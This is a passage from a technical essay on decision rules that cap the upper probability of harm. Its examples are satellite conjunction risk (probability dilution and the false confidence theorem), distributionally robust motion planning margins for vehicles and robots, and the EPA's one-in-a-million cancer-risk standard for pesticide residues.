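The probability peaks when σ is d/√2, or 141 m, and then falls, which analysts call probability dilution. For the same estimated miss, the operator moves the satellite when the error is 1,000 m but leaves it where it is when the error is 2,000 m. The exponential term keeps rising towards 1 as σ grows, since an estimated miss of 200 m becomes weaker evidence against a collision. But the first term shrinks faster, because the cloud spreads over a larger area and less of it lies inside the disc.

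A very small σ also gives a low collision probability, but for a good reason. If σ is only 30 m and the estimated miss distance is 200 m, the satellites will almost certainly miss each other.

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, describe a situation in which dilution would make sense. A satellite is certain to be hit, and its only working thruster fires in a random direction, so a stronger push is more likely to save it. The push makes the orbit itself vary, whereas recalculating the same orbit from worse radar data doesn't move the satellite.

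The last column of the table shows what dilution does when the objects really are heading for a direct hit. Any estimated miss distance is then due entirely to tracking error, and exp(−d²/2σ²) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With a threshold T, the operator moves the satellite only if this term exceeds 2Tσ²/R², so

share of direct hits caught ≈ 1 − 2Tσ²/R²

or zero if that is negative. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, give a more general version for errors that differ in the two directions. In the example, the share reaches zero at an error of about 1,414 m. Beyond that, the operator would stay on course even if the tracking data put the miss distance at exactly zero.

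### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues calculated the same kind of detection rate for a threshold of 4.4 in 10,000, which NASA then used to classify a pass as high risk. When the position error was ten times the combined radius of the two objects, an operator would recognise 91.2% of direct hits as high risk. The rate fell to 64.8% at twenty times the radius and to zero above about 34 times. For two objects with a combined radius of 5 m, 34 times the radius is 170 m, and errors of hundreds of metres are normal.

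They argue that the fault lies in using a probability distribution to describe ignorance about a fixed fact. Their theorem covers any method that turns data into a distribution for an unknown quantity, provided the distribution has a density with a finite peak. Let θ be the true value. For any α and p between 0 and 1, there is a set A that does not contain θ and for which

Pr( the method gives A a probability of at least 1 − α ) ≥ p

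Here Pr is the probability over the random errors in the data. With α at 0.01 and p at 0.99, for example, there is some false statement to which the method will almost always assign 99% certainty.

The proof uses a small region B around the true value θ. The probability of B is at most the peak density times the size of B, so a small enough B has probability at most α in at least a share p of all possible data sets. In those data sets, the region outside B gets probability at least 1 − α, even though θ is inside B. More data does not remove the problem, because one can always choose a smaller B.

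The theorem guarantees only that some false statement will receive too much belief, and that statement may be of no interest. A surveyor measuring a field, for example, seldom asks whether its length is within a nanometre of 90 metres. Balch and colleagues accept that analysts must check case by case whether the affected statements matter. They do matter for satellites, because B is the collision disc, which is only metres across, and the false statement is that the satellites will miss each other.

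The deeper complaint is that probabilities are additive. The probabilities of "collision" and "no collision" must sum to 1, so lowering one raises the other, even when the data are too poor to support either. The same restriction applies to any threshold on a single probability, including one in an AI guardrail that averages the probability of harm over several theories. With a credal set, the lower probabilities of "collision" and "no collision" can both be close to zero.

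### Confidence regions

Balch and colleagues base their proposed remedy on what they call the Martin–Liu validity criterion, rather than on a collision probability. The criterion is a limit on error: if a statement is false, the chance that the data will give it a belief of 1 − α or more must be at most α. Confidence regions meet this requirement. The procedure for drawing a 99% confidence region captures the true value in 99% of repetitions, and a statement is given 99% belief only if it holds throughout the region.

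The operator draws an ellipsoid around each satellite's predicted position and acts if the two overlap, after allowing for the satellites' size. Ellipsoids of four standard deviations each have a confidence of about 99.9%. An operator who manoeuvres at every overlap would miss at most 0.227% of real collisions, however poor the tracking, provided the stated errors are correct. Worse data makes the ellipsoids larger and leads to more manoeuvres. The operator can also wait for better data, which shrinks the ellipsoids.

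Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, agree that the usual figure misleads but think a single number can still suffice. They simulated two satellites with a combined radius of 2.00 and a true separation of 1.99, just close enough to collide. As the noise grew, the usual method gave increasing confidence in a miss. Their confidence distribution gave more than 95% confidence in a miss for only 5% of the data sets. In one example, with an observed separation of 5 and an error of 2.5, it gave 0.222 for a collision, while the usual method gave slightly under 0.05.

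Balch and colleagues include confidence distributions among the methods their theorem covers. Cunen and colleagues claim an exemption only for statements that the distance lies in some interval, but "the satellites will collide" is such a statement, so the disagreement makes little difference here.

When R is small compared with σ, their number is close to exp(−d²/2σ²), the second term of the earlier formula. For an estimated miss of 200 m, it is 0.37 when σ is 141 m, 0.98 when σ is 1,000 m and 0.995 when σ is 2,000 m. It rises as tracking gets worse because it leaves out the term that causes dilution. It is a p-value, the probability that tracking error would produce an estimated miss at least this large if the objects were on a collision course. An operator who read 0.995 as the probability that they are on a collision course would be badly wrong.

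### Taking the highest probability instead

Under a threshold on the upper probability of harm, the operator deals with dilution differently, by repeating the ordinary calculation for every error size they consider possible.

There are good reasons to doubt any single value of σ. SpaceX complains that some operators publish error estimates too small to cover their satellites' actual movements. Newman (2025), in *Excursus on Calculation Differences for Satellite Conjunction Risk Assessment*, explains that NASA and the US Defense Department use different data, so they can calculate different values for the same close approach without either being wrong.

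If the operator in the example knows only that σ lies between 100 and 2,000 m, the upper probability of a collision is 0.0037, reached at 141 m. This exceeds a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, so the rule forbids staying on course. If the operator becomes less sure and extends the range to 5,000 m, the peak is still at 141 m and the answer stays the same. The best argument for using an upper probability here is that ignorance about σ can no longer turn a refusal into a permission.

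*Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues, 2025) reports that some operators already calculate the highest collision probability over the possible uncertainties and compare it with a fixed threshold, though operators have given little formal thought to where that threshold should be. The French space agency, CNES, multiplies each object's error estimate by a range of factors and takes the largest resulting probability. Sanchez and colleagues describe a close approach in which, little more than a day ahead, the ordinary probability was below 1 in 100,000 but the CNES figure was above 1 in 1,000. CNES moved the satellite, and the last three tracking messages before the manoeuvre fitted the higher figure better.

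This maximum gives much weaker protection against missed collisions than the remedy of Balch and colleagues, though the two are easy to confuse. In the example, the upper probability exceeds 1 in 10,000 only if the estimated miss distance is below about 1,210 m. Suppose the true σ is 2,000 m and a direct hit is coming. The estimated miss distance will then be more than 1,210 m in 83% of cases, and the operator will stay on course. The table compares four rules in this situation. The ellipse rule uses one ellipse for the combined error of both objects. Like the two rules that use an ordinary probability, it assumes that the operator knows σ is 2,000 m.

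| Rule | Manoeuvre if the estimated miss is below | Direct hits caught |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probability, threshold 1 in 10,000 | Never | 0% |
| Highest probability for σ from 100 to 2,000 m, threshold 1 in 10,000 | 1,210 m | 17% |
| Ellipse of three standard deviations | 6,020 m | 99% |
| Ordinary probability, threshold 3 in 10 million | 6,400 m | 99.4% |

At this error size, SpaceX's low threshold achieves about as much as the ellipse. Balch and colleagues would point out that the threshold's detection rate still depends on the tracking error, and would be only 85% at an error of 10 km.

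The ellipse rule can also be written as a threshold on an upper probability, with a credal set containing every distribution that gives the confidence region a probability of at least 1 − α. If the region does not touch the collision disc, the upper probability of a collision is α. If they overlap, it is 1, because some distribution in the set puts all its weight on the overlap. Manoeuvring at every overlap is therefore the threshold rule with a tolerance of α. This credal set allows distributions of any shape that meet the condition on the confidence region, whereas the other remedy's set contains only bell curves centred on the estimate.

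### Collisions missed, or collisions per pass

A rule that catches only 17% of direct hits may still meet a tolerance of 1 in 10,000. That tolerance is meant to limit how often a permitted pass ends in a collision, whereas the ellipse rule limits the share of collisions that the operator fails to prevent. When collisions are very rare, a rule can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. If 0.00005 is the correct frequency for passes like the one with an error of 2,000 m, then 20,000 of them will produce one collision on average, and an operator with no better data would have to manoeuvre for all 20,000 to be sure of preventing it.

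Morris and colleagues show that the standard calculation treats every relative position in the plane as equally likely before the tracking data arrive. Whether 0.00005 is the correct frequency depends on this assumption. The stated error describes how estimates scatter around the true position, and the calculation needs the assumption to infer how the true position scatters around the estimate. The assumption may be a fair expression of ignorance, but nobody has shown that it matches how often real satellites pass at each distance. Every distribution in the credal set for σ shares it, so taking the maximum over σ gives no protection if it is wrong. An operator who doubts it would have to add distributions to the set based on other starting assumptions.

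The evidence so far is limited. Morris and colleagues added up the ordinary collision probabilities of two satellites over 2021–2024 and compared the totals with a model of the debris in similar orbits. The totals roughly agreed with the model for one satellite. For the other, the collision probabilities gave a much higher risk than the model, although Morris and colleagues had expected any error to be in the other direction. Neither result suggests that the ordinary probabilities are too low on average, but the debris model could also be wrong.

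### What the extra caution costs

Sanchez, Vasile and colleagues tested a rule based on plausibility, a kind of upper probability from the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence. Each close approach generates a series of tracking messages. ESA relies mainly on the latest message, while the team's method uses the whole series. It treats the messages as samples from an unknown family of distributions, puts bounds on that family and divides the possible positions and errors into up to 243 weighted boxes. The belief that the collision probability is at least 1 in 10,000 is the total weight of the boxes in which every combination of position and error gives a probability that high. The plausibility also includes the weight of boxes in which only some combinations do.

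They set the plausibility threshold so low that one box is enough to exceed it. The first step therefore checks whether the highest collision probability in any box reaches 1 in 10,000. The second step uses the gap between belief and plausibility. If the gap is small shortly before the encounter, the rule requires a manoeuvre. If it is large, the rule classes the case as uncertain, and someone has to investigate.

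The test used 36,072 close approaches of Swarm-A, an ESA satellite that studies the Earth's magnetic field, from 2015 to 2022. ESA singled out 20 for closer attention and moved the satellite twice. With the data available one day before each encounter, the plausibility rule flagged 175. The default setting classed three of these as manoeuvres and 172 as uncertain. A looser limit on the gap classed 98 of them as manoeuvres. With the final message of each series, the rule flagged 295, and the looser limit classed 220 of those as manoeuvres. A plain threshold rule has no class for uncertain cases and would refuse all 175 or all 295. The uncertain class keeps the number of manoeuvres close to ESA's, but only by giving analysts far more cases to examine.

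NASA analysts Hejduk, Snow and Newman (2019) argue in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events* that operators should treat a diluted probability like any other. They grant that a low figure from poor data does not show that a satellite is safe. They compare it to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park. The cars are probably not side by side, but only because few pairs of cars are. They nevertheless argue that operators should presume a miss and require good evidence before moving a satellite, because manoeuvres interrupt scientific work and can go wrong, for example if a thruster sticks.

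Hejduk and colleagues also appeal to debris that nobody can track. They estimate that about 95% of the objects that could destroy a satellite are too small to appear in the catalogue, and operators launch anyway. They find it odd to demand manoeuvres when a new radar reveals some of these objects but the data remain ambiguous, because detection does not increase the risk those objects pose.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because a risk that an operator cannot avoid is no reason to accept one that the operator can easily avoid. The decision should depend on how much risk a manoeuvre removes and what the operator gives up to make it. Hejduk and Snow make a better point, that a manoeuvre based on poor data has to be large and the operator may be unable to confirm that it makes the satellite safer.

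The strongest part of NASA's defence is the number of extra manoeuvres that alternative rules would require. Hejduk and colleagues applied three rules to about 11,000 close approaches of twelve spacecraft. One day before the approach, a rule based on the ordinary probability would have required action in 33 cases, one based on the maximum probability in 75, and an ellipse rule at 95% confidence in 335. They thought that even the increase from 33 to 75 would become unmanageable once better radar had added more objects to the catalogue.

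Hejduk and Snow's later figures are more favorable to the maximum over σ. At 600 to 800 km, using it would add a little over one event a year for each spacecraft, which they do not consider a major disruption. At 350 to 500 km, it would add three or four to the existing seven or eight. An ellipse of three standard deviations would require action 75 to 90 times a year in the higher band and 229 to 248 times in the lower one, which they think operators would not or could not bear. On these figures, the complaint that a threshold on the upper probability forbids too much holds for the ellipse rule but not for the maximum.

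Some of the same analysts have since documented how much the ordinary rule misses. Morris and colleagues estimate that, one day ahead, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 on the ordinary probability would on average detect 71% of direct hits by tracked objects for the satellite Terra, 70% for NOAA 20 and 39% for the Fermi telescope. Acting whenever the p-value is at least 1 in 10,000 would detect 99.99%, but would require about eight times as many manoeuvres. Raising that cut-off to 0.1 would still detect about 90%. Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, including Hejduk, find in *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (2025) that p-value rules offer a better trade-off between missed collisions and false alarms than the ordinary probability. Morris and colleagues suggest that a fixed detection rate could be worth the extra manoeuvres, especially for large constellations whose satellites steer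 themselves.

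## A vehicle that must keep its distance from a wall

A satellite operator decides about one close approach at a time, but the software that steers a car or a warehouse robot has to choose a series of movements, often several times a second. Control engineers therefore build the threshold rule into the search for a plan. The software then picks the best plan among those whose upper probability of a collision stays within the tolerance. For a vehicle driving beside a wall, the rule becomes a safety margin, and its width depends on how much the engineers know about the vehicle's position errors.

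### The planning problem

A plan is a sequence of control inputs u, such as steering angles and accelerations, for the next N time steps. Its cost J(u) may include travel time, energy and the distance left to the goal. With ε for the tolerance, since t usually means time in this field, the problem is:

minimise J(u)

subject to sup { P(collision at step k | u) : P ∈ C } ≤ ε for k = 1, …, N

*U-OBCA* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets up a parking problem this way, with a separate constraint for each obstacle at each step. In model predictive control, the software carries out only the start of the plan, measures where the vehicle is, and plans again.

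Benefits enter through J, so a faster plan beats a slower one if both satisfy the constraints. As in the plant manager's second stage, a plan that breaks the constraints is rejected however much it would save. *Distributionally Robust Control with Constraints on Linear Unidimensional Projections* (Tzikas, Fiechtner and colleagues, 2025) applies the worst case to the expected cost instead. This is Gamma-maximin, so a vehicle that used it would need a numerical penalty for a collision.

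### How wide the margin must be

Suppose the plan keeps the car a distance m from the wall, and the car's actual position differs from the plan by an error X towards the wall, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The car hits the wall if X is at least m. If the engineers know that X has a Gaussian (normal) distribution, the constraint becomes

m ≥ σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − ε)

where Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ε. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) uses this condition for a robot moving among pedestrians. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty* (2025) treats the edge of another car in a similar way, as a straight boundary in an uncertain place.

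If the engineers know only the mean and variance, the credal set contains every distribution that has them. Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided relative of Chebyshev's, then gives the margin. For any s ≥ 0, the average of (X + s)² is σ² + s². A quantity that is never negative can reach a given level with probability at most its average divided by that level, so

Pr(X ≥ m) ≤ (σ² + s²) / (m + s)²

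The right-hand side is smallest when s = σ²/m, which gives

Pr(X ≥ m) ≤ σ² / (σ² + m²)

This is at most ε when

m ≥ σ · √((1 − ε)/ε)

At a tolerance of 1%, the margin is 9.95σ, compared with 2.33σ for the Gaussian. A smaller margin would not be enough, because the set includes a distribution under which the car is 9.95σ too close to the wall 1% of the time and 0.10σ too far away the rest of the time. Madani, Lisser and Toffano derive both multipliers for a wider class of problems in *Distributionally Robust Complex Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2026).

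Real position errors seldom look like that worst case, which has a small lump of probability far from everything else. If the engineers can assume that the distribution has a single peak, the one-sided Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality reduces the margin to σ·√(4/(9ε) − 1) for tolerances up to 1/6. If the distribution is also symmetric, the margin is σ·√(2/(9ε)).

| What the engineers assume about the error | Margin at 1% | Margin at 0.1% | Margin at 0.05% |
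|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.33σ | 3.09σ | 3.29σ |
| Mean, variance, one peak, symmetric | 4.71σ | 14.9σ | 21.1σ |
| Mean, variance, one peak | 6.59σ | 21.1σ | 29.8σ |
| Mean and variance only | 9.95σ | 31.6σ | 44.7σ |

With a standard deviation of 10 cm and a tolerance of 1% for each wall, a car 2 m wide would need a corridor about 2.5 m wide under the Gaussian assumption and about 4 m wide if the engineers knew only the mean and variance. Tightening the tolerance to 0.1% adds a third to the Gaussian margin but more than triples the margin based only on the mean and variance. The margin therefore depends most on the shape of the distribution's tail when the tolerance is strictest, and the tail is where engineers have the least data.

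Every margin in the table assumes that σ is correct. If the engineers know only a range for σ, they can use the highest value in it, because the margin is proportional to σ. Because a long wall blocks everything on one side, larger errors always make a collision more likely, so the dilution that troubled satellite operators doesn't arise.

### Learning the set from data

A Wasserstein set contains every distribution within a chosen radius of a sample of errors or predicted positions. The radius is a Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest version is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. To find the highest probability of collision in the set, the software moves sample points into the wall, starting with the closest, until the average distance moved across the whole sample reaches the radius.

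Many planners limit the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) instead of the probability itself. CVaR is the average loss in the worst ε share of cases. If the loss is how far the car has gone into the wall, with a negative value when it is clear, a CVaR of zero or less guarantees a collision probability of at most ε. The CVaR limit is usually stricter than the probability limit because it also counts how severe the violations are. Beklaryan, Barseghyan and colleagues (2026), in *DR2-MPPI*, prove a simple bound:

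highest CVaR in the set ≤ CVaR of the sample + radius / ε^(1/p)

Here p is an exponent in the definition of the Wasserstein distance. With p = 1 and a tolerance of 1%, each centimetre of radius adds a metre to the margin, because moving the worst 1% of cases by a metre moves the distribution by only 1 cm on average. With p = 2, which penalises long moves more heavily, each centimetre adds only 10 cm.

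*Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (Gracia, Ho and colleagues, 2026) notes that more data allows a smaller radius. A set based on mean and variance doesn't benefit in the same way, because an engineer who knew both exactly would still need 9.95σ.

But justifying a small radius can take an enormous sample. Gracia and colleagues used 100 million simulated trajectories. They know of no earlier planner of their type that calculated a radius large enough to guarantee that the set contains the truth. The others treated the radius as a setting to tune. Beklaryan and colleagues also chose their radii by experiment and do not claim a statistical guarantee.

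### One step or the whole drive

The planning problem above has individual constraints, which limit the risk at each step. *Learn-To-Propagate* (2026) describes this as the common form in motion planning. A car with a 1% risk at each of 20 steps may have a 20% risk over the whole plan. A joint constraint instead limits the probability of any collision during the plan.

The simplest way to enforce a joint constraint is to use Boole's inequality, by which the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. If the tolerance for the drive is 1%, each of the 20 steps gets a tolerance of 0.05%. The Gaussian margin then rises 41%, from 2.33σ to 3.29σ. The margin when only the mean and variance are known rises from 9.95σ to 44.7σ, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. With a σ of 10 cm, that larger margin would keep the car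 almost 4.5 m from the wall, more than the width of a typical traffic lane.

Whether Boole's inequality is too cautious depends on which relations between errors at different steps the credal set allows. If it allows any relation, it includes a distribution in which no two of the 20 collisions can happen on the same drive, so the probability of a collision during the drive is exactly the sum of their probabilities. In practice, a badly aligned sensor might push the car towards the wall at every step. The collisions would then tend to happen together, and the whole drive would be only slightly riskier than its riskiest step.

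Assuming independent errors hardly helps. With 20 independent risks of 1%, the total risk is 18.2%, not much below Boole's bound of 20%. Madani and colleagues use a formula with a parameter θ, which is 1 for independence and rises as the errors become more closely linked. To keep the risk of the whole drive at 1%, each step can have a risk of 0.0502% when θ is 1 and 0.22% when θ is 2. At θ = 2, the margin for a known mean and variance falls from 44.7σ to 21.1σ. But choosing θ = 2 removes distributions from the credal set, and engineers need evidence to justify that.

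Risk allocation divides the total tolerance unevenly. A car that spends 18 steps in the open and two in a narrow gap needs more of the tolerance in the gap. Suppose the software gives each of the two steps in the gap 0.45% and spreads the remaining 0.1% over the other 18. The Gaussian margin falls from 3.29σ to 2.61σ in the gap and rises to only 3.86σ elsewhere. If only the mean and variance are known, the margin falls from 44.7σ to 14.9σ in the gap but rises to 134σ, or more than 13 m, elsewhere. Uneven allocation therefore works well when the open stretches have room for the larger margins. The software can also find the shares by trial, taking tolerance from steps that don't use it, giving it to those at their limit, and planning again.

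*Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (Chen and Doerschel, 2026) avoids dividing the tolerance by treating the largest violation anywhere in the plan as a single uncertain quantity and limiting its CVaR over a Wasserstein set.

### What caution cost in recent experiments

Wang and colleagues simulated a car 4.8 m long and 1.96 m wide that had to park in a space 8.4 m by 2.4 m while another obstacle moved past. They compared their planner at two tolerances with a version that ignored uncertainty, and tested each plan in 1,000 trials with random position errors. The objective, for which lower values are better, combines parking time, error in the final position and control effort.

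| Planner | Cost | Trials without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | 10.32 | 1.4% |
| Tolerance of 10% | 10.54 | 87.0% |
| Tolerance of 1% | 37.18 | 97.1% |

At a tolerance of 10%, the car took much the same route as the planner that ignored uncertainty, so it achieved most of the safety gain with only a 2% increase in cost. At 1%, it waited for the obstacle to pass before parking, and the cost rose to three and a half times as much. The stricter plan reduced the share of trials with a collision by 10.1 percentage points and raised the cost by 26.64. On expected cost alone, it is better only if a collision costs at least 264, about 25 times as much as the quicker manoeuvre. That seems a reasonable cost to assign to a damaged car, but the constraint would have required the slower plan even if a collision had cost 50.

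Even at the 1% tolerance, 2.9% of the trials ended in a collision. This doesn't break the rule, because the tolerance applied separately to each of five obstacles at each of 100 steps. To guarantee 1% for the whole manoeuvre by splitting it equally, the planner would have to allow only 0.002% for each obstacle at each step. The margin would then be 4.11σ for a Gaussian distribution and 224σ if only the mean and variance were known.

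The parking test gives little evidence about the value of doubting the error distribution, because the simulated position errors were Gaussian and the planner's Wasserstein sets were small and centred on Gaussians. The test therefore mainly compares allowing for errors with ignoring them. Wang and colleagues also left one obstacle free of position errors so that the car could satisfy the constraints at its final position.

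Three other planners that allow for uncertainty were too cautious to find any plan, because they represent the car and the obstacles as ellipses. The smallest-area ellipse that encloses this car is 2.77 m wide, so it would not fit into the 2.4 m space even if every position were known exactly.

In a second test, a simulated wheelchair crossed 100 random corridor scenes. The planner of Wang and colleagues succeeded in 97, a planner that ignored uncertainty succeeded in 35, and four planners that use ellipses succeeded in 82 to 84. Wang and colleagues' planner had an average cost 8.6% higher and an average time 1.8% longer than the planner that ignored uncertainty. But these averages leave out failed runs, so the figures for the planner that ignored uncertainty cover only the 35 scenes it completed. If those scenes were easier than the rest, the comparison overstates how much accounting for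 uncertainty adds to cost and time.

Gracia and colleagues tested how the choice of credal set affects whether a robot can find a path. They compared a new planner that uses a Wasserstein set with two earlier planners that use the mean and variance. One earlier planner divides the tolerance for collisions equally among obstacles, and the other divides it unevenly. Each planner ran 100 times on each map, with 300 seconds per run to find a path. The paper gives the required probability of safety as 0.01, which only makes sense as a 1% tolerance for collisions.

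| Map and errors | Mean and variance, equal split | Mean and variance, uneven split | Wasserstein set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random obstacles, Gaussian | 13% | 25% | 81% |
| Random obstacles, non-Gaussian | 3% | 9% | 76% |
| Passage of width 0.5, Gaussian | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Passage of width 0.5, non-Gaussian | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Passage of width 0.3, Gaussian | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Passage of width 0.3, non-Gaussian | 0% | 0% | 33% |

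The figures are the shares of runs in which the planner found a path. When the robot followed the paths in simulation, it succeeded 99% to 100% of the time, which means the earlier planners often rejected paths unnecessarily. The uneven split helped on the random maps but could not produce a path through a passage that the margins blocked completely. The Wasserstein planner needed about 15 seconds on the random maps with Gaussian errors, while the earlier planners took less than one second when they succeeded. The comparison included no planner that ignored uncertainty, so the experiment measures the difference between credal sets but not the full loss of performance due to robustness.

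The experiments by Beklaryan and colleagues come closer to testing robustness itself, because one of their baselines limits CVaR without the extra margin in case the distribution is wrong. In 100 simulated runs per scenario, their controller had no collisions when driving a ground vehicle and collided in one run when flying a small drone. In hardware tests with the drone, it was the only controller that avoided collisions in all five runs. Five runs are weak evidence, because a controller that crashes 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of completing five without a collision.

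### Plans that allow for later corrections

A rule that judges one movement at a time can let a car drive into a narrowing alley. Each metre forward may stay within the tolerance until the car reaches a point where continuing, stopping and reversing all exceed it. A planner that looks far enough ahead rejects the route at the entrance.

Planning ahead can also make the rule less strict, because the plan can account for later corrections. Suppose each step adds an independent error with standard deviation s. If the plan fixes 20 steering commands in advance, the standard deviation of the total error reaches 4.47s by the last step. When only the mean and variance are known, a tolerance of 1% then requires a margin of 44.5s. If the car instead measures its position accurately and corrects half the deviation at each step, the standard deviation never exceeds about 1.15s, and a margin of 11.5s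 is enough for the same tolerance.

For linear systems with Gaussian errors, Shariatmadar and colleagues note that the planned inputs do not affect the spread of future positions, so the software can calculate the margins before it looks for a path. Many controllers keep this advantage by using a correction rule that engineers fixed in advance. Chen and Doerschel let the software choose the corrections together with the plan, which makes the calculation harder. They prove that, if the fixed rule allows at least one plan with some room to spare, their controller can find a plan from at least as large a range of starting states.

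### When no plan passes

Sometimes no plan satisfies the constraints. Wang and colleagues call this the "freezing robot problem", a term from robotics. Stopping is not always a safe default, as the example of the self-driving car in mid-journey showed.

Engineers try to prevent this problem by designing for recursive feasibility, which means that if a plan exists now, one will still exist at the next step whatever happens in between. According to Chen and Doerschel, this is generally impossible when errors have no upper bound, as with a Gaussian, because a large enough disturbance can always push the system into a state from which no plan passes. They therefore assume that disturbances stay within known bounds. Every plan must end in a terminal set, a group of states in which a simple backup controller can keep the system within its limits under any disturbance within those bounds. For a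 car, this might mean standing still in a safe place. Further constraints ensure that the system can still reach the terminal set whatever disturbances occur on the way.

The backup must therefore meet a stricter standard than the plan, which may break a limit with probability ε, while the backup may never break one within the assumed range of disturbances. A requirement of this kind had to be dropped from the heating-oil model. It works here only because the engineers assume a maximum size for the disturbances, and the guarantee does not hold for a stronger gust.

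Zheng, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributionally robust two-stage model predictive control*, add a penalty for violating the limits to the objective that the controller minimizes. Because the penalty doesn't forbid any plan, the controller can always find one without a terminal set, even when disturbances have no upper limit. Beklaryan and colleagues also use a penalty, which begins when the risk passes a set level. But under a penalty, a large enough saving in time can outweigh additional risk. A car could keep the hard limit as long as some plan satisfies it and switch to the penalty only when none does. This would preserve the tolerance in normal driving and still give the car a plan when it is already too close to the wall.

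## Pesticide residues and the one-in-a-million standard

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses something close to a threshold rule to decide which pesticide residues to allow on food when the concern is cancer. It makes a deliberately high estimate of the lifetime cancer risk and generally allows the residue if the estimate is no more than about one in a million. The EPA has to rely on an estimate because nobody can count the cancers caused by, for example, traces of fungicide on tomatoes. There would be too few to notice among the cancers people get anyway.

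The proposed action is to allow a certain amount of a pesticide on a certain food. The harm is a cancer from eating the residue over a lifetime. The default is to refuse, and the government can then seize food that contains the residue. EPA and US law call the permitted amount a "tolerance". "Residue limit" is clearer, because the tolerance in the threshold rule is the one-in-a-million risk.

### From rat tumours to a lifetime risk

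The evidence usually comes from animals. *Analysis of Federal Records Regarding the Cancer Hazards and Risks* (2026), by the Center for Food Safety, an advocacy group critical of EPA, describes the standard experiment. The manufacturer runs or pays for a study in which groups of rats eat different daily doses for two years, or mice for 18 months, while a control group eats none. The doses are far higher than anyone would get from food, so EPA has to extrapolate.

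Under EPA's 2005 cancer guidelines, analysts fit a curve to the tumour counts and find a dose near the bottom of the observed range, such as the dose that causes tumours in an extra 10% of animals. Suppose the best estimate of that dose is 76 mg per kilogram of body weight per day, with a lower 95% confidence limit of 38 mg. Analysts normally use the 38 mg figure, which treats the chemical as twice as potent as the best estimate implies.

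They then convert the dose to a human one by assuming that equivalent daily doses rise with body weight to the power of 3/4. A 70 kg person weighs 200 times as much as a 350 g rat, so the dose per kilogram falls by the fourth root of 200, about 3.8, to roughly 10 mg. Finally, unless they have good evidence for another shape, they draw a straight line from that point down to zero dose and zero risk. Its slope is 0.1/10, or 0.01 per mg/kg per day, and

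lifetime risk ≈ slope × daily dose

A daily dose of 0.0001 mg/kg of the pesticide carries an estimated risk of one in a million. For a 70 kg person, that is 7 micrograms a day from all food and drinking water combined.

Before 2005, EPA put the confidence limit on the slope itself. It used the multistage model, in which the probability of a tumour at dose d is

P(d) = 1 − exp(−(q₀ + q₁d + q₂d² + …))

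At low doses the extra risk is about q₁d. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser 1986) explains that the analysts first found the best-fitting curve and then replaced q₁ with the largest value the data could not reject at the 95% level. This usually doubled or tripled the estimated risk, but sometimes raised it by several orders of magnitude. The biggest jumps can occur when the best-fitting q₁ is zero, because the curve then implies almost no extra risk at low doses, but data from a few hundred rats cannot rule out a small positive slope.

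### A confidence limit inside one model

Under either method, the "upper bound" is a confidence limit within a chosen model. If the model is right, the limit will be at least as high as the true potency in 95% of experiments. It accounts for chance in which rats developed tumours, but not for error in assuming that the dose-response line is straight or that people react as rats do.

The upper probability of harm in the threshold rule is the highest risk under any model still taken seriously. It matches the risk calculated from a 95% upper confidence limit on potency only if the credal set is very narrow, with one distribution for each potency that the data do not reject. Every distribution in that set assumes the same type of dose-response curve and the same conversion from rats to people. Even if both assumptions are correct, the set will leave out the true potency in 5% of experiments.

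The choice of curve can affect the estimated risk far more than the confidence limit does. In the example, the permitted dose is 100,000 times lower than the dose that gives a 10% risk, so a straight line puts the risk at one in a million. If risk fell with the square of the dose rather than linearly, it would be one in 100 billion. The choice of curve therefore changes the estimate by a factor of 100,000, compared with a factor of two for the confidence limit. EPA warns in its guidelines that goodness of fit is not an effective way to choose between curves that all fit the data adequately.

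The straight line usually gives a higher risk than other models, so choosing it is partly like taking the highest estimate across models. Nichols and Zeckhauser report that most scientists saw the linear model of the time as an upper bound. But EPA can use a nonlinear method when it has enough evidence about how the chemical causes cancer. The guidelines describe the estimates only as more likely to overstate the risk than to understate it.

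### How the law reached one in a million

Congress began with a much stricter rule, the Delaney Clause of 1958, which said that no food additive could count as safe if it caused cancer in people or animals. According to the court opinion in *Les v. Reilly* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1992), Congressman Delaney was reacting to the approval of small residues of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, and wanted the door "slammed shut and locked". Scientists told Congress that they could not determine a safe level for any carcinogen. If every dose carries some risk, the clause amounts to a risk threshold of zero.

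The Delaney Clause applied to pesticides only in some foods. On raw crops, EPA could weigh a pesticide's risks against the need for an adequate and affordable food supply. The National Academies' *Regulating Pesticides in Food* explains that the law did not let EPA consider benefits in processed food, where the clause applied to any residue that became more concentrated during processing than the raw-food limit allowed. A pesticide could therefore be banned from tomato paste while a more dangerous one remained legal because it did not concentrate.

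In October 1988, EPA tried to replace the Delaney clause's zero-risk standard for cancer-causing additives with one that allowed a "de minimis" (negligible) risk, defined as less than one in a million over a 70-year lifetime. It therefore continued to allow four pesticides (benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin) in products such as raisins and peppermint oil. A federal appeals court overturned the decision in 1992. The judges held that the clause left EPA no discretion to allow an additive once tests had shown that it caused cancer. They acknowledged criticism that the clause was unwise, but said that only Congress could change it.

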